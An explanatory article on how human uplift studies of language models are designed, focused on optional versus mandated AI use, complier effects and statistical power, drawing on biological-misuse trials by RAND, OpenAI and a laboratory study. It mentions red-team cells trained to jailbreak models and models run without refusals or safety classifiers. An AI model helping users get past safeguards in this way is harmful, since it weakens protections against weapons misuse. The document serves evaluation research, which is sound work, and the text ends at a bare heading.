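# Optional and mandated AI use in human uplift studies

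## Uplift studies and the decision to permit or require AI use

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how an AI model changes what people can do compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Most such studies test large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and many use tasks that stand in for misuse, such as planning an attack or breaking into a computer network. Researchers run these studies because a model's score on a written test poorly predicts what a person would accomplish with it. For example, a model can beat experts on questions about laboratory protocols but still give little help to a student who does not know what to ask.

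*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five bench tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use ordinary online resources (Google, Wikipedia, YouTube) but not language models, which were blocked on both the laptops and the network. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had the same tasks, equipment and number of sessions, so a difference in their performance larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the models.

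Access to the models is the treatment, the 77 people who had it are the treatment group, and the 76 who did not are the control group. Randomisation means that chance decides who is in each group. Without it, the comparison would be nearly useless, because people who choose to use AI tend to differ from people who don't. They may be keener or more technically able, so a difference in results could reflect those traits as well as the effect of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 proposed standards for the field, gives this "severe selection bias" as the main reason to randomise.

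The control group always has something to work with. One researcher pointed out that a programmer without an AI assistant still has autocomplete, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who run these randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The size of the uplift depends on what the control group has, so uplift over a search engine differs from uplift over textbooks.

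Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials find no gain, or a loss. Institutions also use the term differently. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has sometimes used it for the difference between one model version and the next. The definitions in both of these 2026 papers cover the effect of "access" to AI *or* its "use", which are the same only if everyone with access uses the model.

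### From optional to mandated use

Randomisation determines which participants get access to the model, but participants who get access may not use it. Researchers therefore have to tell the treatment group in the briefing what to do with the model, and this instruction can take several forms.

Under optional use, participants choose whether to use the model. The laboratory trial took this approach, letting the treatment group freely use any of the models supplied. Under encouraged use, researchers urge participants to use the model, train them in it or pay them to use it, but still let them decline. Under mandated use, participants must meet a stated minimum, such as a set number of prompts per task or a first draft that comes from the model.

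These are points on a scale, and real studies often fall between them. For example, Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants four hours of training in using language models before randomly assigning them to groups. The training cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups, but it may well have made the participants who then received models readier to use them. Even at the far end of the scale, researchers do not have full control. A mandate can enforce behaviour they can count, such as sending the required ten prompts, but a participant can still ignore every reply.

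The control group is usually forbidden to use AI at all, so the standard design compares prohibiting AI with permitting it. This comparison is valid as long as the result is not read as comparing not using AI with using it.

### Three questions that need different rules

Making AI use optional is a good way to measure how access affects people's performance. A company that releases a model does not make its customers use it. Some will ignore it, some will try it once, and a few will rely on it heavily. If the trial's participants resemble those customers, a treatment group that is free to choose will show the same mix of use, and the right result is the average effect over the whole group, including non-users. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

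When AI use is optional, the group average mixes users with people who never used the model, so it does not isolate the model's effect on users. Restricting the analysis to users loses the protection of randomisation, because they selected themselves. Researchers can instead require use, randomise encouragement to use the model, or keep use optional and estimate a complier effect, which is the effect on people who use the model because they were given access. Requiring use brings in people who would otherwise not have used the model, some for good reason, so the average describes a population that would not exist outside the experiment.

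To find out what a determined and skilled user could achieve, researchers have to do more than require AI use, because participants can still prompt badly. They also have to supply elicitation, which means getting the model's best work by giving participants training, practice, better tools, a version that does not refuse, and enough time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies confuse this question with the one about access. In this researcher's view, people measure how well users do a task with AI now, but for safety purposes they want to know how well users would do after a few more years of getting better at it.

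The right question depends on who needs the answer. A hospital deciding whether to buy AI licences for its staff should care about the effect of giving them access. An official worried about a patient and capable terrorist group should care about how much AI helps a skilled user, and an average that includes people who never logged in offers little reassurance about that.

### The first two studies, both from January 2024

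The practice of letting participants choose whether to use AI goes back at least to the two studies that shaped the field. Both concerned biological weapons and tested models from 2023, so their numbers are out of date, but their designs are still worth examining closely.

RAND, an American research organisation, published the earlier study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of the attacker. Forty-five people worked in 15 "cells" of three. The main comparison used twelve cells, divided equally among four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Eight experts scored the plans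 from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and a plan's viability was the geometric mean of the two scores.

The cells with a model averaged 3.30 and the internet-only cells 3.52. That difference of 0.22 points against the models had a p-value of 0.64, which means that chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large. Taken separately, LLM A came out 0.12 points above the internet and LLM B 0.56 below, neither of them distinguishable from zero. With four control cells this is no surprise. By Mouton and colleagues' own reckoning the exercise could have detected a shift of about one full point, and a difference of 0.22 would have needed a sample ten times larger. (The usual rule, by which the sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, gives something nearer twenty.)

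Every cell received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, which covered how to converse with one, set its standing instructions, write better prompts, and "jailbreak" it, meaning get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Mouton and colleagues refer throughout to cells having access to a model, but never state whether those cells had to use it.

The debriefs suggest that cells chose for themselves whether to use the model. One LLM A cell found it so unhelpful that they "defaulted to using Google instead". The logs support this account, showing that LLM A refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the web. A stricter rule on using the model might not have changed much for this cell, since it would mostly have led to more refusals.

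Partway through its study, RAND added a cell of people practised in jailbreaking and equipped them with LLM B. The cell earned the highest score of all 15, 5.24 against 3.57 for the internet-only cell in the same scenario. It had started late, and it skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, the researchers concluded that the plan's biology came from diligent reading of the academic literature and that the team had not relied on the model for the central tactics either. Going by group labels alone would therefore credit the model with a plan that owed very little to it.

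Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. This conclusion answers the question about skilled users, but the comparison of scores came from a design suited to the question about access. The researchers had also read the logs and found nothing of critical help to an attacker, and they stated that the results could not disprove the existence of risk. Still, concluding that the models cannot help because cells with access did no better requires an assumption about how hard the cells tried, and the report gives no rule of use to support one.

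OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes a trial with 100 individuals rather than teams: 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. All participants worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

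Access to GPT-4 raised experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without the correction.

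OpenAI disclosed much more than RAND about its rule on AI use, though mainly in an appendix. The researchers told participants with GPT-4 to use whatever source they "found most helpful", including the model, internet search and their own knowledge. They told the control group that any use of generative AI would lead to disqualification. OpenAI described using the model as "strictly optional", and a small but significant fraction of participants with access either never used it or used nothing else. The analysis did not adjust for how much each participant used the model.

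OpenAI acknowledged that its results might understate the model's strength if participants didn't use it when it would have helped. It defended optional use as realistic, arguing that hostile actors might also wrongly dismiss language models and that leaving the choice to participants best imitates how people behave outside a trial.

That defence fits the access question. It fits less well with the company's aim of building a "tripwire" to signal when a model called for caution, or with its stated principle of eliciting the full range of the model's capabilities. Much of the design does serve that principle, since participants had training in how to prompt, time to practise, and, for the experts, a model that did not refuse. But these measures only help people who already want to use GPT-4. On the scale above, the trial made AI use optional, with some encouragement, and its headline results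 average over all participants, including any who chose not to use the model.

That March, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had limitations serious enough that their findings "should not be considered conclusive", and that their value was in shaping better research.

### Why the rule matters outside the laboratory

Governments and companies now rely on this kind of evidence. Paskov and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and state laws in New York and California that require developers to publish safety evaluations. Developers' own safety frameworks also base safeguards on whether a model crosses certain thresholds in testing. An uplift study can be used under any of these laws or frameworks, and the person deciding whether to release a model will often see only one number and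 a sentence of description.

Under optional use, a measured uplift close to zero could mean that the model had nothing to offer, or that it had plenty to offer but too few people asked. Only the first reading supports a release with light safeguards. OpenAI observed that in this setting a false negative, a danger that the test misses, may do far more harm than a false alarm. It has since said, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that it is not acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how much protection is enough. Decisions made in advance have to allow for users who are more capable and persistent than the average volunteer. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had such users in mind in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which they also wrote for RAND, only a year after its null result. They argued that models could already guide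 "motivated users" towards a biological weapon. The models had improved in between, but a motivated user also differs from a study cell that could go back to using Google instead of the model.

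## How non-use changes the measured effect

When participants with access to a model don't use it, their results still count towards the treatment group's average, so the measured effect shrinks. Evaluators of social programmes worked out how much it shrinks decades before anyone ran an uplift study, because some people randomly assigned to a programme never turned up. Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, set out ways to estimate a programme's effect despite these no-shows.

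Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with a search engine alone. Of those who get access to a model, 60% use it, and using it raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. Nobody in the control group uses AI. With 100 people in each group, the control group has 10 successes. The treatment group has the 10 it would have had anyway, plus 20% of its 60 users, which is another 12. So the measured effect of access is 12 points, although the model gave its users 20. In general:

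intention-to-treat effect = take-up × complier effect

Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, derive this by splitting both groups in two. The treatment group's average is the average for users and the average for non-users, weighted by their shares. Because people were assigned at random, the control group contains the same proportions of people who would and would not have used the model if they had had it, though we can't tell them apart. If access does nothing for people who don't use the model, the non-users do equally well on average in both groups, so they cancel out when we subtract one group's average from the other's. This leaves the gain to users multiplied by take-up, and dividing by take-up gives the gain to users, here 12 / 0.6 = 20. Peck, Litwok and Keele (2016), in *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation*,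 note that evaluators commonly call this division the "Bloom correction".

The formula holds even if users and non-users are very different people. Suppose the 60 users are more able, with a 14% chance of success unaided, and the other 40 have a 4% chance. The control group still averages 10% and the treatment group 22%. A common form of per-protocol analysis drops the non-users and compares the remaining 60 with the whole control group. This would give a gain of 24 points (34% against 10%). Comparing users with non-users within the treatment group would give 30 points (34% against 4%). Both figures combine the model's effect with the users' greater ability.

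### Compliers, never-takers and always-takers

Some people in a control group use AI despite the rules, so the theory has to allow for departures from assignment in both directions. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sorts people by what they would do under each assignment. In an uplift study, compliers use the model if they are given access and go without AI otherwise. Never-takers don't use it under either assignment, and always-takers use AI under both, even if that breaks the rules. Defiers use AI only if they are told not to.

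Imbens (2014) gives a medical example in *Instrumental Variables*. Researchers sent randomly selected physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu, and followed 2,861 patients. About 31% of patients got the vaccine if their physician had received the letter, and 19% if not. So about 19% of patients were always-takers, 69% were never-takers, and the remaining 12% were compliers, who got the vaccine only if their physician received the letter. The letter reduced flu-related hospital visits by an estimated 1.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1). Dividing by the share of compliers gives an estimated reduction of 12.5 points (standard error 9.0) from the vaccine itself, among compliers. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The division increases the estimate and its standard error by about the same factor, so it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

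Imbens calls the complier effect an unusual thing to estimate, because no one can be certain which patients it describes. A vaccinated patient whose physician got the letter could be a complier or an always-taker. An uplift study that keeps AI away from its control group is easier to interpret, because everyone in the treatment group who uses the model is a complier. But who complies still depends on the trial. A clumsy interface or a model that often refuses will put off all but the keenest participants, whose average gain may be quite different from that of the larger group who would use a smoother product.

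The ratio equals the complier effect only under certain assumptions. Without them, as Angrist and his co-authors point out, it is only one intention-to-treat effect divided by another. Assignment must be random, which an uplift study ensures by design. There must be no defiers, which is a safe assumption in most trials. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* introduces this assumption only where people in both groups depart from their assignment. Assignment must change use substantially, or the divisor is close to zero. Participants must not affect one another, for example by passing AI answers to a friend in the control group.

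The remaining assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects results only through use, so having access to AI without using it changes nothing. Imbens considers this the most critical assumption and typically the most controversial.

### When access alone changes the result

Motivation could easily violate the exclusion restriction in an uplift study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that access to AI may make people more motivated and engaged. A participant who learns that she has one of the best models available may try harder at the whole task, including the parts she does by hand. A control participant who feels disadvantaged by the assignment may give up early. Either reaction widens the gap between the groups, even if no one sends a prompt.

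Heckman and his co-authors give a formula for the resulting error:

estimated effect on users = true effect on users + (share of non-users ÷ take-up) × effect of access on non-users

If access alone raises the non-users' success rate by 3 points, the intention-to-treat effect in the example becomes 13.2 points and the estimate for users becomes 22, which is 2 points too high. The error grows quickly as take-up falls. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital trial in which patients got free access to a chatbot before their consultation, but used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). At that rate, the same 3-point effect on non-users would add 14.5 points to the estimate for users. Reporting only the effect of access therefore makes more sense as take-up falls.

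The same error arises if researchers set the bar for "use" too high. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests defining compliance by a rule, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. That rule is reasonable for monitoring a trial, but the share of people who meet it is a bad divisor. Suppose 40 of 100 people use the model constantly and gain 25 points, 20 use it occasionally and gain 10, and 40 never use it. The intention-to-treat effect is 12. Dividing by the 60% who used it at all gives 20, the correct average for users. Dividing by the 40% who met the stricter standard gives 30, more than anyone gained, because it attributes the occasional users' gains to the constant users. For this calculation, take-up has to include everyone whose result the model could have changed.

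The estimated effect of use also depends on whether take-up is counted by doctor or by visit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. About 15% of the doctors who received a scribe never used it, and the others used it only some of the time, so the scribes were on in just 30 to 34% of visits. One of the scribes cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. Dividing that by the roughly 85% of doctors who used a scribe at least sometimes implies a time saving of 11% for those doctors. Dividing it instead by the roughly one-third of visits where the scribe was on implies a saving of around 30% in those visits, provided the scribe changed nothing in the others. Both figures are complier effects, but the second is nearly three times the first.

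Participants who never use the AI at all can also be too few to change the measured effect much. Even if a tenth of the experts with access to GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2024 trial had never used it, correcting for this would raise their accuracy gain only from 0.88 points to 0.98.

### What a mandate adds

Under optional use, only the users contribute to the measured effect. Under mandated use the non-users contribute as well, by whatever amount the model would have helped or hindered them:

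optional effect = take-up × effect on users

mandated effect = take-up × effect on users + share of non-users × effect on non-users

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves:

mandated effect − optional effect = share of non-users × effect that use would have had on them

Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards if a model raises success by 15 points or more. The optional-use trial in the example measures an increase of 12 points, so the company adds none. The result of a mandated-use trial would have depended on how the 40% who didn't use the model would have performed with it.

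| Effect use would have on non-users | Optional-use result | Mandated-use result | Alarm at 15 points under mandated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 points | 12 | 20 | Yes |
| +7.5 points | 12 | 15 | Just |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | No |
| −5 points | 12 | 10 | No |

If the non-users would have gained as much as the users did, the optional-use trial fails to flag a model well above the alarm level. If the model would have confused them or wasted their time, and so lowered their scores by 5 points, mandating its use lowers the average to 10, and the optional-use trial measures a larger effect. Mandated use is therefore not always the cautious option.

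An optional-use trial cannot distinguish between these rows. Imbens makes the general point that never-takers are observed only without the treatment, so any estimate of its effect on them is an extrapolation. The data can still give a range for the mandated effect. In the example, 10% of the non-users succeeded unaided. Using the model could at worst have made all of them fail, and at best have made the other 90% succeed too, so the mandated effect is between 12 − 4 = 8 points and 12 + 36 = 48 points. The same kind of calculation on the flu data gives a range for the vaccine's effect on the whole population, from a 24-point fall in hospital visits to a 64-point rise. Such ranges are valid but rarely of much use. To narrow them, researchers need another group of participants who are required to use the model.

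Any guess about how AI use would affect the non-users depends on how well people are assumed to choose. Imbens recounts an old economic model in which everyone is free to hunt or fish and picks whichever they are better at. If participants chose equally well between the AI model and the search engine, the AI model would help none of the people who chose not to use it. Its effect on them would be zero or negative, and requiring its use could never produce better results than leaving it optional. Heckman and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to a job subsidy. People take a subsidised job only if they find nothing better, so the effect of the offer is the value of having that option. Access to an AI model is also an option, but participants in an uplift study often face an unfamiliar task with a tool they know only slightly, so they have little basis for choosing well. If a mandated-use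 group did better than an optional-use group, that would be good evidence that some people were choosing not to use a model that would have helped them.

The identity is exact only if everyone obeys the mandate and the people who would have used the model by choice gain just as much when they are required to use it. The second condition may fail, because someone who would have consulted the model on one difficult step must now consult it on all of them, and could lose some of that step's gain on the easy ones.

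### The cost in sample size

Non-use also makes a real effect harder to detect. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed measuring an experiment's power by the smallest true effect it has a good chance of detecting. This effect is a fixed multiple of the standard error, which falls only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Since the measured effect is proportional to take-up, the required sample is roughly proportional to one over take-up squared.

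The table below shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. It uses the earlier example, in which users' success rate rises from 10% to 30%.

| Take-up | Effect of access | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 59 |
| 60% | 12 points | 143 |
| 30% | 6 points | 490 |
| 17% | 3.4 points | about 1,400 |

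These numbers grow somewhat more slowly than the rule predicts, because success rates near 10% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 30%. The rule is exact for a score whose spread stays the same. With a take-up of 17%, like that of the hospital chatbot, a study using such a score would need a sample about 35 times as large as it would with full use.

Uplift studies are seldom large enough to reliably detect an effect diluted by non-use. A trial with 77 people in each group, about the size of the 2025 laboratory trial, would detect the 20-point effect nine times out of ten. With 60% take-up, it would detect the resulting 12-point effect only slightly more than half the time. If only half of the cells given a model in RAND's 2024 exercise had really used it, the model would have had to raise those cells' plan scores by about two points, instead of one, for the exercise to be likely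 to detect an effect.

Dividing the effect by take-up afterwards doesn't restore the lost power, because the standard error has to be divided too. With 143 people per group, the 12-point effect has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20 points, and the 20-point estimate for users has an interval of about 6 to 34. Strictly, the second interval should be slightly different, because take-up is itself an estimate. Heckman and his co-authors found that ignoring this made no practical difference in a job-training evaluation with well over 1,000 people in each demographic group. Most uplift studies are far smaller and should account for this uncertainty.

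Contamination, where people in the control group use AI, also shrinks the measured effect. If 15% of the control group secretly uses AI, use differs between the groups by 45 percentage points instead of 60. The measured effect falls to 0.45 × 20 = 9 points, and the required sample nearly doubles, from 143 to 276 per group. To get the complier effect, researchers must then divide the measured effect by the difference in use, 45%, because always-takers use AI in both groups and cancel out. The complier effect therefore excludes always-takers, which is a problem for misuse research because people who want AI help enough to break a study's rules may resemble a determined attacker more closely than compliers do.

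*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) shows how weak a trial can be when most people already have the tool. Gallegos built a chatbot for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and emailed a random third of the 303 students to encourage them to use it before the midterm exam. University rules did not allow him to exclude the other students, and 51% of them used it without the emails. The emails raised reported use by 11 percentage points and grades by 0.05 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread), with a standard error of 0.12 SD. Dividing by the 11-point difference in use gives an effect of use of about 0.5 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.6 to 2.5. That interval is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in the rise in use, which could be close to zero (its own interval just includes zero). By the rule above, the trial had the power of one about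 80 times smaller in which all of the treated students used the chatbot and none of the others did. Its null result on the midterm is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot did nothing for the students who took it up.

### Stating in advance which effect the trial is for

The 12-point and 20-point results in the example are both correct because they measure different effects. Drug trials face the same problem when patients stop taking their tablets or switch to another medicine. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers, researchers should write down the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before the trial starts. They should also state how it accounts for "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement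 means or whether it exists. In an uplift study, not using the model can be one of these events.

Under a *treatment policy* strategy, researchers count every participant's result, whether or not they used the model. They treat non-use as part of having access, so the estimand is the intention-to-treat effect of 12 points. Under a *hypothetical* strategy, researchers estimate what the effect would have been if everyone with access had used the model. That effect could be 20 points or 10, depending on how much the model would have helped the non-users.

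ICH notes that researchers can imagine many hypothetical scenarios and that some are of more interest than others. This matters for uplift studies, where people might all use a model because the rules of a trial require it or because months of practice have taught them that it is worth using. A mandate comes close to the first scenario, but a patient attacker's situation resembles the second. The complier effect belongs instead with what ICH calls a "principal stratum", a part of the population that researchers define by how its members would respond.

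Researchers can treat different events differently, and can even divide one event by its cause. For example, a participant may give up on a model because it refuses to answer or because the login fails. If the question is what a product will do once it is on sale, refusals are part of the product, so a treatment policy strategy suits them. A broken login is a fault of the study, so researchers would rather know what would have happened without it. Quitting the study altogether leaves missing data, which ICH wants researchers to handle in the analysis rather than in the definition of the estimand.

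*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a "sensitivity check". That order is sensible, but the label is wrong by ICH's standard, which reserves "sensitivity analysis" for testing the assumptions behind an estimate of the same estimand. The complier effect is a different estimand, so a complier effect of 20 and an intention-to-treat effect of 12 would not suggest that either estimate is fragile.

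Some statisticians think the treatment policy strategy can cover events that nobody listed beforehand. EIWG (2025), a working group on estimands, has told ICH that it is still unclear whether researchers must name every event they can think of, however rare. Uplift researchers should at least name non-use and state the rule on AI use that participants were given, which RAND's 2024 report left out.

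### The arithmetic on a real trial

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports enough about use in both groups to apply all of this. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Of these, 562 had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another 621 people started in one of the two groups but didn't finish. Completion rates were close, at 64% with the assistant and 66% without it, so the missing data probably did little to distort the comparison.

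The instructions encouraged participants to use the assistant but said that using it was optional and that their pay depended only on their answers. Overall, 84% of participants used it, including 81% of those with less than half of a post-school qualification and 86% of those with more education.

The control group was told not to seek outside help. To check, the researchers saved a copy of each draft every minute and recorded whether participants left the page. In the control group, 31% left the page at some point. The drafts of 6% contained direct traces of AI, such as stray pieces of a chatbot conversation, and in another 7% the text suddenly grew by as much as it did for people using the assistant. The researchers counted both as non-compliant, for a total of 13% of the control group (11% of the less educated and 15% of the more educated). The difference in AI use between the treatment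 and control groups was therefore 70 percentage points among the less educated and 71 among the more educated.

Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD for the less educated and by 0.834 SD for the more educated. Dividing these effects by the differences in use between the groups with and without access (0.70 and 0.71) gives complier effects of about 1.77 and 1.17 SD, roughly 40% larger. Cruces and colleagues explicitly chose to estimate the effect of access. They note that estimating the effect of use instead would not change their qualitative conclusions, because the difference in use was nearly the same at both levels of education.

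The correction depends on how accurately the researchers detected unauthorized AI use. If the 7% with suspicious jumps in length had not used AI, the difference in use across the whole sample would be 78 points instead of 71, and the complier effects would be about a tenth smaller. The researchers also looked for AI use only among people who had left the page, so they would have missed a participant who read answers off a phone and typed them in. Any such missed cases would make the true complier effect larger than the estimate.

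Non-use could also affect the paper's main finding. The more educated participants scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated without access to the assistant, and 0.139 SD higher with it, so access closed about three-quarters of the gap. Cruces and colleagues take the remaining quarter as a sign that education still matters when people work with AI. But 19% of the less educated never used the assistant, compared with 14% of the more educated, and the less educated had more to gain from it. If the non-users would have gained as much as compliers with the same level of education, a fully effective mandate would have raised the less educated group's average by 0.34 SD and the more educated group's by 0.16 SD. The less educated would then have scored about 0.03 SD higher than the more educated.

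This trial cannot establish whether the non-users would have gained that much. People who ignore a free assistant may be the ones who would struggle to benefit from it. The chat logs also give some support to the researchers' own reading, since the more educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised their conversations better. The remaining gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.11). It may partly reflect skill with the assistant and partly who chose to open it.

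## What novices did with free access in laboratory biology

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Nearly everyone with access to a model used one at least once, so the few who never did can't have lowered the measured effect much. It is less clear whether the rest used the models often or skilfully enough to benefit.

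Most participants were undergraduates, about half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

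Participants got a goal for each task and little else. They had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try again as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Both groups received four hours of AI training in general skills, such as writing prompts, using image tools and guarding against made-up answers, with no examples from the tasks ahead. The AI group could then use the models freely, but only during sessions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants probably met fewer refusals than the RAND cells that had gone back to Google. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August, for the last two weeks.

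### Few successes in either group

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, and so did five of the 76 without.

| Task | AI group | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the main result rules out very little. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 2.6. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group would have needed 13 successes to reach statistical significance against the control group's five.

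Hong and colleagues had expected far higher completion rates. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and they chose the sample size to detect that difference. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

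Forecasters and experts had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, with medians of 30% for the internet-only group and 40% for the AI group.

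The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks. The smaller lead in producing a virus may partly follow from the lead in growing cells, because participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting the virus.

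After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of any benefit.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are cumulative, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead at the later steps even if AI is no further help. Still, getting started is a real obstacle for a novice who doesn't know what to ask for, and the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner. Together, the results suggest that free access to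 the models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest advantage, most visible early in a task. An effect as large as the researchers had planned for looks unlikely.

### What participants did with the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a session. They ran fewer internet searches than the control group and used the models more often than any single website.

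Total use per person varied widely around the average, from almost no tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) to 1.4 million over the eight weeks. Two people left within 48 hours without opening a model, so at most 75 of the 77 (97%) used one.

Correcting for non-use changes the estimate little. Access raised success at growing cells by 13.6 percentage points, and dividing by the share of people with access who used the models gives 14.0. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI, two of them only once. Counting all four as users raises the estimate only to 14.8 points. These figures describe the effect of use as it happened, including light and clumsy use. The correction cannot estimate what the same people would have gained by using the models more or better.

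Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. This could matter in a laboratory, where a photograph of unhealthy cells or an unfamiliar machine may be easier to produce than a good description. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the count covers only the OpenAI and Google models. The data from Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, did not include uploaded files.

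Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the AI group it ranked above every individual language model, although that comparison splits support for the models among several products. Video probably did well because much of the work depends on knowing how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like, and a video can show both.

Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than the difficulty of the work.

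Those similar ratings, together with attendance, are fairly good evidence that resentment in the control group did not inflate the effect of AI. If that group had felt cheated and given up, we would expect it to report more frustration or have more dropouts, but 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

### An attendance rule in place of a usage rule

Hong and colleagues' main analysis estimates the intention-to-treat effect. They also ran a per-protocol analysis, which they say estimates the effect "under ideal adherence conditions". In a trial of AI, readers might take that to mean the effect on people who used the AI properly.

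In practice, the per-protocol set selected participants for attendance rather than AI use. To enter it, a participant had to show "engagement" and complete the intervention. Engagement required one recorded interaction in eight weeks. A web search or attendance at a training event was enough, so someone in the AI group could qualify without ever sending a prompt. Completing the intervention meant attending at least 35 sessions or finishing all five tasks early.

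In the per-protocol analysis of growing cells, which included only regular attenders, success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. The p-value was 0.025, below the usual threshold, compared with 0.059 in the full sample. But the AI group led by 11 successes in both analyses (53 against 42 in the full sample, 51 against 40 among regular attenders). The result became significant because the per-protocol analysis dropped 25 people, only four of whom had succeeded.

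One analysis estimates the effect of access on all participants, and the other estimates the effect of access on participants with good attendance. Neither isolates the effect of using a model, because neither accounts for what participants did with the models.

### Weak models or weak use

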